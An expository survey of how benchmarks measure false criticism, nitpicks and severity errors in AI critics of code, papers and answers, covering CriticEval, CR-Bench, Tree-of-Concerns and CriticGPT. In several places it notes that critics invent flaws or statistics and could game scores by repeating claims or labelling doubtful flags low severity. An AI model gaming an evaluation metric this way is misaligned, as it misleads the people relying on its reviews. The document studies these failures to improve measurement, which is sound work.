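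One example suggests how the judge weighs omissions. A user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and a model replied with a long, repetitive list that began with chopped vegetables. The one-sentence critique said that the reply did not provide the recipe, which was correct and was the main fault. When GPT-4 could see the reference critique, it scored this critique 2 out of 10, mostly because it left out the other problems and offered no suggestions. Without the reference, GPT-4 gave it 8.

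Lan and colleagues present the lower score as the more reasonable one, and a single sentence is little help to someone rewriting the recipe. But in another of their examples, a critic comparing two translations claimed that one had translated "clarinet" correctly, when that translation used "flute". That critique also missed other errors, and it got a 4. The completely true critique therefore scored lower than one with a false claim, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two come from different tasks.

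### How often CriticEval's critics invent flaws

Human annotators sorted the failures of the critiques into 11 categories, plus one for other cases. Six apply to both feedback and comparison:

- The critique misses errors.
- It lacks suggestions, or its suggestions are poor.
- It treats correct content as erroneous.
- It contains errors of its own.
- It is correct but too complex.
- It is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant.

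The third category is false criticism. Two more categories apply only to comparison (too little analysis of the differences, and the wrong preference), and another three apply only to correction.

The critics' most common failures in feedback were missed errors and missing or poor suggestions. Lan and colleagues also found that critiques with either omissions or inaccuracies usually got lower scores. This doesn't establish how much a false criticism lowers a critique's score, because the same critique can invent one flaw and miss another, so the average score for one kind of failure partly reflects the others. A direct test would add a false flag to one copy of each critique, remove a true flag from another copy, and compare the two drops in score.

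Lan and colleagues give a numerical breakdown for GPT-4-turbo and a group of human annotators. The table shows the results for feedback. The counts in brackets are inferred from the smallest totals that reproduce all the published percentages.

| Failure | GPT-4-turbo | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Misses errors | 18.0% (100) | 21.2% (276) |
| Missing or poor suggestions | 18.7% (104) | 24.5% (319) |
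| Treats correct content as erroneous | 16.4% (91) | 11.4% (148) |
| Contains errors of its own | 15.8% (88) | 15.3% (199) |
| Correct but too complex | 10.1% (56) | 9.1% (118) |
| Wordy, repetitive or irrelevant | 14.9% (83) | 12.1% (158) |
| Other | 6.1% (34) | 6.5% (85) |

By this breakdown, GPT-4-turbo invented flaws nearly as often as it missed them. The table's percentages are shares of all failures, so they don't show what share of critiques contained a false criticism.

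### Whether the scoring favors coverage

The human critiques received lower subjective scores than GPT-4-turbo's for feedback (5.6 against 7.8), comparison (5.2 against 7.9) and correction (6.6 against 7.7), but humans had higher objective scores for all three. Lan and colleagues attribute the subjective gap in feedback and comparison to the human critiques being less comprehensive, although they contained significantly fewer mistakes. If so, the subjective score rewarded coverage much more than precision.

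The percentages don't quite support this explanation. They add up to 100%, so a critic that leaves out a lot will have a smaller share of false criticisms. The inferred totals are 556 failures for GPT-4-turbo and 1,303 for the people. If both totals cover the same number of critiques, the people made more false criticisms (148 against 91) and missed more errors, so they deserved their lower score under almost any rule. If several people critiqued each answer, their rate of false criticism could still be lower than GPT-4-turbo's, and the comparison doesn't rule this out.

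Another possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, and people changed only about a quarter of the feedback text on average. GPT-4-turbo's own critiques will therefore tend to resemble the references in content and organization. The judge is also a GPT-4 model. Lan and colleagues found no relationship between the average length of a model's critiques and its score, which is evidence against a simple bias toward long critiques. But the judge could still give higher scores to critiques that make the same points as the reference.

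The human comparison is thus weak evidence that the rule favors coverage. The koldskål example is more direct evidence, but it is a single case. CriticEval's results on correct answers are more informative about restraint, because the critic has little or nothing to find in those answers. The table gives six critics' subjective feedback scores by answer quality.

| Critic | Low | Medium | High | Correct |
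|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.39 | 8.08 | 7.86 | 6.07 |
| GLM4 | 8.05 | 7.74 | 7.23 | 6.82 |
| Claude-instant | 6.49 | 5.76 | 5.29 | 6.17 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.80 | 4.73 | 4.63 | 6.04 |
| Auto-J-13B | 4.87 | 4.38 | 4.24 | 3.10 |
| UltraCM-13B | 4.07 | 3.88 | 3.07 | 4.84 |

GPT-4-turbo beat GPT-3.5-turbo by about three points on flawed answers but by only 0.03 on correct ones, and four other critics outscored GPT-4-turbo on correct answers. Auto-J and UltraCM, both trained to write critiques, had nearly the same average score (4.21 and 4.12), but on correct answers UltraCM scored highest and Auto-J lowest. MetaCritique's leaderboard, which uses only flawed answers, had ranked Auto-J first.

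Over-criticism would explain these drops, but a single rating can't confirm it, since the judge might also have given low ratings for vague praise. Some of the "correct" answers may also be flawed, because outside mathematics and coding they are GPT-4's final drafts after several rounds of revision.

### What later work changed

*MM-CRITIC* (2025) extended CriticEval's method to models that handle images and kept the reference critique's score at 8 points. Other work has changed the unit being scored, what critiques are compared against, or the weights.

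*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how similar peer reviews have become, offers the most useful change to the unit. It defines a claim as a distinct problem that the reviewed paper's authors would answer with one fix or one reply. The model that extracts claims skips praise and summary, merges restatements, and splits a long comment only if its parts need different fixes. Under this definition, the four facts about the razors would not count, and the false objection would be the critique's only claim.

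*EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to improve models that judge answers, instead keeps praise, vague remarks and every repetition as separate claims. This records the critique faithfully, but if a score credited each repetition of a true claim, a critic could raise its precision by repeating itself.

The number of claims also depends on the software that extracts them. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, compared several extractors. One produced 739 claims, another 923 and a third 2,464. Their precision against a reference set of claims was nearly identical (0.87 to 0.89), so precision did not reflect the threefold difference in number. None of the three scored above 0.45 on a 0-to-1 scale for whether a claim makes exactly one checkable assertion. Two benchmarks that use different extractors can therefore report very different numbers of false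 claims for the same critiques.

Some projects check whether a critique's points agree with a reference critique instead of whether they are true. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) defines precision as the share of a critique's points that match a human critique, so a critic can lose precision without saying anything false. *PaperTrail* (2026), which covers a system that answers questions about research papers, describes another problem with matching. If the critic's claims are finer-grained than the reference's, valid claims may go unmatched, making measured precision too low. The reward-modeling paper also has a separate prompt for a judge to assess whether a critique is accurate, given the answers themselves, which is closer to MetaCritique's precision.

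Changing the weights can keep a critic from earning points for side remarks. In the benchmark of defective questions with images, Li and colleagues first check whether the critic noticed the defect and then rate its diagnosis. A diagnosis gets 2 points if it pinpoints the main defect, 1 if it is relevant but misses the root cause or partly strays from it, and 0 if it is unrelated. True background facts earn no points. *RPCBench* also scores whether a critic detects a false premise separately from how it handles the premise afterward. The critics tested usually handled a false premise adequately once they had noticed it.

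*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of arguments, mostly on philosophical and political topics. The experts rated how central the disputed issue is, how strongly the critique attacks it, how correct the critique's claims are, and how much of the text is "dead weight" that doesn't criticize the argument. They also gave each critique an overall rating, in which one fatal mistake can outweigh several true statements.

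One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique accepts that the argument is valid but says it fails to get from "is" to "ought" because the first premise already contains an "ought". That reason is wrong, since the premise only reports what Dahlia believes. Another critique places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, because calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Three experts rated the first critique between 0 and 0.05 overall and the second between 0.95 and 1.

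Counting correct statements would give the first critique a much higher score. Its three statements are that the argument is valid, that the argument doesn't bridge the gap, and that the first premise contains an "ought". If the second critique is right, two of the three are true, for a precision of 67%. The experts rated the first critique's correctness between 0 and 0.2. But such ratings are laborious, and even a short argument and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

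A benchmark without the budget for expert ratings can still avoid most of the distortion. It can count one claim per fix, as *Twice-Told Critiques* does, and check each claim against the work itself, as MetaCritique does. It can also report the average number of false claims per critique, as Barkallah and colleagues do for proofs, because a critic can't lower that number by adding true statements.

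## Judging criticisms that are missing from the answer key

Matching a critic's flags against an answer key works only if the key is complete, and keys for real papers and programs rarely are. For example, *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which presents a benchmark and a critic for research papers, lists five limitations in its key for the 2020 paper on DDSP, a method for synthesizing musical sounds. The critic reported eight. One was that the experimenters didn't repeat their runs, so the small gap between two quality scores (2.79 and 3.16) could be due to chance. That objection seems reasonable, but it isn't in the key, so it would count as a mistake.

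A flag that matches nothing in the answer key can be false, true but trivial, or a real discovery. Counting all unmatched flags as false understates a critic's precision, while ignoring them, as *FLAWS* does, lets a critic invent flaws without penalty. Someone has to judge the unmatched flags to measure false criticism.

### An audit of 100 unmatched flags

The benchmark in *Tree-of-Concerns* covers 414 papers, mostly on machine learning, with 1,905 limitations that their authors didn't acknowledge. About half of the limitations come from peer reviews and the rest from criticisms in later papers. The critic consists of five agents that each look for one kind of problem, another that defends the paper against their claims, and a moderator that decides which claims to keep. On 100 test papers, an average of 40.3% of the critic's claims matched the answer key, compared with 22.5% for the best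 of three simpler critics.

The critic's developers then sorted 100 randomly chosen unmatched claims by hand.

| What the unmatched claim turned out to be | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, but more specific than the key | 40% |
| Plausible, but missing from the key | 27% |
| Already acknowledged in the paper | 20% |
| Incorrect | 13% |

A claim in the first group might name one missing experiment where the answer key contains only the general criticism that the experiments were insufficient. The incorrect claims included made-up statistics and complaints about missing comparisons that were actually in the supplementary tables.

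Of the critic's claims, 60% went unmatched and 13% of those were incorrect, so if the sample is representative, only about 8% of all its claims were false. Counting the first two groups as valid would raise the critic's precision from 40% to about 80%.

These estimates are rough. The sample of 100 unmatched claims contained 13 incorrect ones, so the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The developers also judged their own critic, which they acknowledge could bias the results, particularly for the claims they called plausible. They didn't audit the simpler critics, so it's unknown whether those critics' unmatched claims were more or less accurate.

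The audit also casts doubt on another of the developers' results. After the debate, a final review could reject any claim that was invalid or that the criticized paper had already acknowledged. It rejected 2 of 908, which the developers interpret as evidence that the debate had removed the bad claims. But by the audit's figures, the review should have rejected about a fifth of the claims in the final output.

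Measured precision can fall simply because a critic becomes more specific. When the developers let the critic split its claims into narrower ones twice instead of once, its coverage of the answer key rose from 36.1% to 37.4%, but its precision fell from 40.3% to 22.1%. They attribute the drop to narrow or overlapping claims that no longer matched the key. Without a second audit, it is unclear how many of the extra claims were false.

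The key is also limited by what reviewers tend to notice. Concerns about fairness make up 0.9% of the key for the test papers but 18.5% of the critic's claims, so most of those claims can't match anything, whether they are insightful or boilerplate. Some entries in the key describe limitations that a critic can't find from the paper alone. The developers examined 50 entries that every critic had missed, and 42% of them depended on later research. One criticism of DDSP comes from a paper published five years later.

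### Sorting code-review comments into three groups

A benchmark can also have a judge rule on every flag. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues did this for code review in *CR-Bench* (March 2026). They started from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs that developers had reported and fixed in open-source Python projects, and traced each bug's repaired lines back to the pull request that had introduced them. They kept a bug if it came from a single pull request and a language model classified it as one a reviewer could have caught. This left 584 items, each with one known bug, and they tested critics on a verified subset of 174.

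One of the bugs is in Django, a framework for building websites. A function that turns web addresses into links has to leave any punctuation at the end of the address out of the link. It measured the punctuation in the plain text but cut the encoded text, where a single "<" takes up four characters, so it could cut in the wrong place and leave stray letters outside the link.

A language model sorts each of the critic's comments into one of three groups:

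- A bug hit identifies the known bug.
- A valid suggestion makes a sound point about something else, which may be another bug or a matter of style.
- Noise is wrong, irrelevant or not worth acting on.

Two measures follow. The known-defect detection rate, which the March version called recall, is the share of known bugs that the critic finds. If *H* is the number of bug hits, *S* the number of valid suggestions and *R* the total number of comments, then

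usefulness rate = (*H* + *S*) / *R*.

The March version also reported a signal-to-noise ratio, (*H* + *S*) divided by the number of noise comments. This equals *U*/(1 − *U*), where *U* is the usefulness rate, so it adds no information.

The same comments can score very low or very high depending on how a benchmark treats those that match no known bug. When GPT-5.2 reviewed each pull request in a single pass, 3.6% of its comments were bug hits, but 83.6% were useful. Based on the published rates, it wrote about 1,320 comments, or 7.6 per pull request. Even if it had found all 174 bugs with one comment each, its precision would have been only 13% if only bug hits counted as correct.

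The usefulness rate fixes this, but it depends on a judgment that has no answer key. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira et al., 2026), a second version published in November, uses three judges instead of one. Each judge sees the comment, a description of the known bug and the names of the files changed in the fix, but not the code. A judge can therefore recognize the known bug but can't check whether a comment about anything else is true. The standard instructions also tell judges to choose "noise" only for comments that are really unhelpful and to call the rest valid. As a result, a plausible false criticism can easily pass as a valid suggestion.

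Pereira and colleagues tested the effect of the wording by having the judges rescore the same GPT-5.2 comments under two other sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, the usefulness rate according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81.7% to 38.2%. Across all nine combinations of judge and instructions, the usefulness rate for the single-pass comments ranged from 15.4% to 99.1%, while the detection rate stayed between 21.8% and 31.0%. The judges can evidently decide fairly consistently whether a comment matches a known bug, but not whether an unmatched comment is useful.

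### Why the two versions of CR-Bench disagree

Both versions compared a single-pass critic with one that uses Reflexion, a method in which a model reviews and revises its own output, here mainly to find bugs it missed. In March, Pereira and colleagues concluded that Reflexion creates a tradeoff, because the critic found more bugs but also produced more noise. In November, *CR-Bench-v2* reported that Reflexion improved both measures for all four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as a judge both times, so its scores for the two models in both versions are the easiest to compare.

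| Critic | March: bugs found | March: useful | November: bugs found | November: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.8% | 66.1% | 32.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 27.6% | 47.7% | 28.2% | 78.5% |

The results hardly changed except for the usefulness of the Reflexion comments, which rose by 23 points for GPT-5.2 and 31 points for GPT-5-mini. This is most likely because the Reflexion critics wrote different comments, since a more generous judge would probably have raised the single-pass scores too.

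Under the November instructions, a Reflexion critic must point to the exact code, explain each bug's consequences and suggest a fix. During the revision, it must also keep any comment it is unsure about. Comments written this way may be more accurate, or they may only be more convincing to a judge that can't see the code. Pereira and colleagues don't discuss the earlier result.

In the November results, usefulness rose in all 12 combinations of model and judge, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. GPT-5.2 also improved under all three sets of instructions. This consistency is good evidence that these judges prefer the Reflexion comments, but weaker evidence that the comments contain fewer false criticisms. The March tradeoff could well return with a judge that reads the code.

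The percentage of useful comments also doesn't measure how much noise a developer has to read. In March, GPT-5.2 wrote fewer comments with Reflexion than without it (about 1,120 versus 1,320), but the published rates imply that more of them were noise (about 380 versus 220). In November, it wrote about 1,600 comments with Reflexion, including about one noise comment per pull request by Claude's standard scores, or four or five by its strict scores.

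Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist shows why a usefulness rate should be reported with a detection rate. On average, the three judges called 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A critic that made only sound remarks about style would have a usefulness rate of 100% and a detection rate of zero.

### Ruling on every flag in an unaltered paper

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) is the most thorough attempt to deal with unmatched flags. It uses four versions of each of 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. One version is the original, and the other three each contain four planted flaws, one of each type. Across those three, every type appears once at each of three severity levels. One preprint had too few equations for the mathematical flaws, which left 357 flaws in total.

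| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited figure of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | 0.34 in the text becomes 0.35 in the abstract | 40% of cases fail and "the remaining 75%" pass |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A mass is added to a quantity without units |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract contradicts the results |

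The altered copies are for measuring detection of the planted flaws. Three language models compare each review with the list of these flaws and decide by majority vote which ones were identified, with a further check of the full paper when they are unsure.

The original copies measure false criticism. GPT-4.1 first picks out the clear criticisms in each review and sorts them into the four types. Each type then gets its own check:

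- For citations, two models read the cited papers, and a third breaks ties.
- For numbers, a program repeats the calculation.
- For mathematics, software tests the equations and their units.
- For general criticisms, three models read the whole paper and vote.

Each flag ends up as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as false flags divided by all flags on the original papers. Despite its name, this is closer to one minus precision than to a false-alarm rate, except that ambiguous flags count as correct.

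They tested 12 critics, including their own multi-agent system, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check calculations. Most of the others used either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a long prompt based on Skepthical's instructions. The table shows eight of the critics.

| Critic | Astrophysics: flaws found | Astrophysics: flags false | Machine learning: flaws found | Machine learning: flags false |
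|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |
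| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |

Neither the false-positive rate nor the share of planted flaws found is enough alone to judge a critic. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini had the lowest false-positive rate of any critic on the machine learning papers, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the planted flaws.

Detection rates varied widely by type of flaw. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other critic found more than 26.7%. Errors in numbers were much easier to find, and Claude Code with the long prompt found 91.1% of them. Blatant flaws were generally easier to find than subtle ones. General flaws were an exception because the subtle ones included typos. The more capable critics found 54% of the subtle general flaws in the astrophysics papers, 41% of the clear ones and 69% of the blatant ones. The clear flaws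 included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results, which matter far more than typos.

False criticism was concentrated in mathematics. Across the more capable critics, 30% of mathematics flags on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers were judged false, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematics accounted for half of all false positives in both fields. An author using one of these critics therefore has reason to be much more suspicious of a claimed mistake in an equation than the overall false-positive rate suggests.

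The rates have several weaknesses. GPT-4.1 removes criticisms that are tentative or open to interpretation, so a critic that hedges its false criticisms may escape the penalty. Skepthical's own mathematics module judges the mathematics flags. Because Skepthical has already used that module to check equations while writing its reviews, its false-positive rate may look better than it is. If the module translates an equation into code incorrectly, it could also reject a correct criticism from another critic.

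The votes on general flags are uncertain too. The judges gave verdicts that correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.93 when they had a list of planted flaws to check against, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they ruled on general flags in the original papers. One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for a single paper, but nobody compared the false-positive verdicts with human judgments.

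### How the false-positive rate can rise while false flags fall

With the one-sentence prompt, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 flags on the 15 original machine-learning papers were false (9.2%). With the long prompt, 9 of 69 were false (13.0%). The number of false flags fell by a quarter, but the false-positive rate rose because the total number of flags fell by nearly half.

This happened because the mix of flags changed. The long prompt roughly halved the number of general flags, which are rarely false. Suppose a critic raises 120 general flags, of which 3% are false, and 12 mathematics flags, of which 67% are false. About 12 of its 132 flags are then false, or 9%. If it raises half as many general flags and just as many mathematics flags, and both kinds stay as reliable as before, about 10 of its 72 flags are false, or 14%.

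An author would probably prefer the reviews from the long prompt. They contained about 0.6 false flags per paper instead of 0.8, and GPT-5.5 also found more of the planted flaws with that prompt (81.1% against 63.9%). But the number of flags that weren't judged false fell from 119 to 60, and some of the missing ones may have pointed out real problems in the original papers. The detection rate doesn't measure that loss because it covers only planted flaws. The drop in false flags, from 12 to 9 in total, is also small enough to be chance.

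### A rule for reporting unmatched flags

A benchmark should put criticisms that match nothing in the answer key in a separate category until someone has judged them. It should then report how many per item were real, trivial, false or undecided, next to the detection rate for known flaws.

Judging every flag is expensive, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. If *m* is the share of flags that match the key and *f* is the share of sampled unmatched flags that are false, then

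share of all flags that are false = (1 − *m*)*f*.

Multiplying this rate by the average number of flags per item gives the number of false criticisms a reader can expect in each critique. If some flags are undecided, the result should be a range, where the lower figure counts them all as real and the upper figure counts them all as false.

The judge needs access to the work being criticized, which the judges in *CR-Bench-v2* didn't have, and shouldn't know which critic wrote each criticism. The sample should include tentative criticisms. Each critic in a comparison needs its own sample, because the share of valid criticisms among those missing from the answer key may differ greatly between critics.

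Real flaws found in this way can go into the answer key, but only after the judge has examined flags from all the critics. Suppose a key lists ten flaws and two critics find five each. If the judge checks only the first critic's flags and adds five flaws that only that critic found, the first critic's detection rate rises from 50% to 67% and the second's falls to 33%, even if the second critic found just as many unlisted flaws that nobody checked.

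## Weighing nitpicks and severity

A criticism can be true and still not be worth raising. Such a nitpick wastes the reader's time, while an invented flaw can lead the reader to damage good work. Checking a critique against the facts removes invented flaws but leaves nitpicks, which are true, so nitpicks need a separate remedy.

### How OpenAI rated CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to rate both problems in 2024, when they built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors saw four critiques of the same program without knowing their source. They answered six questions about each one on a scale from 1 to 7:

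- Does it point out the known bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other critiques?

One of CriticGPT's critiques shows why a single rating would not be enough. The program it reviewed was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that files in a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing, and ended by saying that all its points had to be addressed. McAleese and colleagues judge that the critique found a real problem but overstated other issues.

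Some of the known bugs were ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already noticed. Contractors planted the others by editing model-written code, then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were asked to check that a critic missed the planted bug in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were harder to find than the natural ones and more severe on average. Both test sets contained only buggy code, so the ratings don't show how often CriticGPT would criticize a sound program.

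Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. But CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than human critiques did, although less often than ChatGPT's.

The form had separate questions for nitpicks and fake problems, but the main results combine the answers. Suppose one critic invents a bug in 30% of its critiques and nitpicks in another 10%, while a second critic does the reverse. Both would score 40%, although the first misleads its readers three times as often. Harmless quibbles may also be a minority of spurious comments. In Mahmud's hardware test, complaints about style and similar matters made up only 15 of the 86 false rejections.

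The questions also don't measure quantity. The scale runs from "no" through "I'm unsure" to "yes", so a rating reflects how certain the contractor is that a critique contains at least one nitpick. A critique with one nitpick and a critique with six should both get a 7.

### Trading length against spurious comments

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented problems, so McAleese and colleagues built a search method that lets the user choose how to balance these effects. It relies on a reward model, a second model trained to predict the contractors' overall ratings.

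CriticGPT's critiques consist of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The search makes the critic start a new quotation and samples four continuations. The reward model scores them, and the two best each get four further continuations, again starting with a new quotation. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

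Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If a length modifier adds 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. If it adds 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but had more spurious claims.

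The length term gives every comment the same bonus, whether it concerns a security hole or a spelling mistake. Only the reward model can account for severity, and it learned to do so from contractors' general impressions, so nobody states how many nitpicks a severe bug is worth. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for training. Testing each setting would require its own round of data collection and training, which they considered too expensive.

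Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's. For a given level of comprehensiveness, these human-model teams produced fewer spurious comments than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

Yet the contractors who rated the critiques hardly seemed to value the difference. They preferred the teams' critiques to human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, a gap within the margin of error. Their instructions were to favor critiques that avoid nitpicks, but overall preferences can evidently fail to reflect a reduction in spurious comments.

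### Severity-weighted F1

A scoring rule can instead use explicit severity weights. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 150 code changes and reported a version of F1 that weights critical findings at 4, high ones at 2, medium ones at 1 and low ones at 0.5.

Suppose a critical flaw weighs 4 and a low-severity flaw weighs 0.5. The answer key has one critical flaw and two low ones, for a total weight of 5. A critic finds the critical flaw, misses the other two and reports six false flaws that it labels low. If every flaw counts equally, its precision is 1/7 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.20. If flaws are weighted by severity, using the critic's own labels for the false ones, the six false flaws weigh 3 in total. Precision is then 4/7, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.67.

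The result depends heavily on how the false flags are weighted, and an invented flaw has no true severity to set its weight. If each false flag had a weight of 1, the same critique would score 0.53. If the critic had labeled its six invented flaws critical and the score used those labels, the critique would score 0.24. Kumar and colleagues had the models assign a severity to every finding, but they don't say how their weighted score counts false flags.

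The weights reversed the order of two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ordinary F1, by 0.365 to 0.343, but lost on weighted F1, by 0.485 to 0.543. Sonnet raised fewer flags (148 against 199), and a larger share of them were correct. It may also have found more of the severe bugs, or Haiku may have attached high severity labels to its false flags. We can't separate these explanations using the published figures. The figures also contain at least one error, because recall falls when two models' findings are pooled, which is impossible. The reversal is therefore better evidence that weights can change a ranking than that Sonnet is the better reviewer.

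When F1 is weighted by severity, a critic should be as certain before flagging a typo as before flagging a security hole. As with ordinary F1, a new flag raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current score. The flag's weight scales the possible gain and loss equally, so it doesn't change this threshold. A true nitpick that appears in the answer key always raises the score, if only slightly.

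Such nitpicks can make up much of a benchmark's answer key. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduced MCR-Bench, a code-review benchmark in which 22% of the defects are trivial, such as misspellings, and another 25% are minor. If all defects counted equally, a critic that reported all the more serious defects but none of the trivial or minor ones would have a recall of only 53%.

### When weighting hides false criticism

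The delivery company DoorDash uses the same four weights in DashBench, which tests code-review systems on 105 of the company's past pull requests. Most of these systems use one model to scan for suspicious code and a second to investigate it. DoorDash published the counts of real and false flags as well as the weighted scores, so readers can see how the weights affect the results. The unweighted precision below is calculated from those counts.

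| Reviewer | Flags | False flags | Precision | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 + Claude Fable 5 | 669 | 132 | 80.3% | 89.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 + Opus 4.8 | 611 | 107 | 82.5% | 87.0% | 53.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 + Opus 4.8 | 574 | 178 | 69.0% | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 84.1% | 30.7% |

Of the first two systems and GPT-5.5, Kimi with Fable raised the most false flags and has the lowest unweighted precision, but it has the highest precision after weighting. Its flags labeled low severity were right 65.3% of the time, compared with at least 94% for each of the other labels. At least 110 of its 132 false flags must therefore have been low severity, and the weighted score counts those less.

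That discount is reasonable if a false claim about a small matter does little harm. But an author still has to read and check it, and that can take as long as checking a serious claim.

The weights also favor severe flaws less than they seem to, because minor flaws are so common. DoorDash's answer key has 40 critical flaws, 136 high, 271 medium and 385 low. The low flaws have a total weight of 192.5, compared with 160 for the critical ones. DoorDash's production system, Sonnet with Opus, has a much higher weighted recall than GPT-5.5 (53.6% against 30.7%), but the two found almost the same share of the critical and high flaws (52.8% against 51.7%). Nearly nine tenths of the lead comes from medium and low flaws. A team that cares mainly about preventing serious failures would learn more from recall at each severity level than from the weighted total.

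Recall tends to rise with severity. Pereira and colleagues found that all four of their code-review agents caught high-severity bugs more often than low-severity ones. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers unrelated to the training method of the same name, reports a similar gap. Its most sensitive reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws in papers and 47% of the minor ones, compared with 31% and 25% for human reviewers. All the flaws that the reviewers invented were minor. If false criticism is usually minor, a severity-weighted score will usually make a critic look more precise than its readers find it.

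### Real flaws with exaggerated severity

A critic can correctly identify a flaw but overstate its severity. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview searched open-source software for security holes and rated the severity of each one it found. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 that it had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

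So 165 of these urgent warnings were false, while 493 were true but exaggerated. A benchmark that checked only whether each flaw existed would miss three quarters of the cases in which a maintainer dropped other work for something that wasn't urgent. OpenAI tracks the two errors separately for Codex Security, its tool for finding vulnerabilities. During testing, it reduced overstated severity by more than 90% and false positives by more than 50%, although it doesn't give the starting rates.

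Critics can understate severity too. GPT-5.5 found 15 of the 40 critical flaws in DashBench, but DoorDash lists no precision for the model's critical flags, probably because the model never labeled a flaw critical. If a score relies on the critic's own severity labels, a critic can exploit this by marking all its doubtful claims as low severity.

A benchmark can limit both problems by weighting each true flag by the severity the judge assigns and each false flag by the severity the critic claimed, since the claimed severity determines how much alarm a false flag causes. It should also report separately how often the critic's severity labels are too high or too low. The accuracy of these labels matters in tools that use them to sort findings. Anthropic's code reviewer, for instance, marks each finding as "Important" or "Nit", and a programmer can safely skip the nits only if the labels are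 reliable.

### What a comment is worth to the reader

OpenAI's code-review team dropped the F1 framework and asked whether each comment is worth the reader's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, define the value of a comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The reader has to check a comment whether it is right or wrong. The saving is what the reader gains if the comment is right, and the harm of a false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong, such as an unnecessary change to the code.

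For example, let a correct comment save 30 minutes, checking take 5 and a false alarm cost another 10. At a 50% chance of being right, the comment is worth 15 − 5 − 5 = 5 minutes. It breaks even at 37.5%. In general, a comment is worth making when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (saving + cost of a false alarm).

Unlike weighted F1, this rule sets a different standard for each severity level. The table uses the same two costs throughout, and only the saving changes.

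| Saving if correct | Probability at which the comment pays |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Never |
| 6 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 37.5% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |

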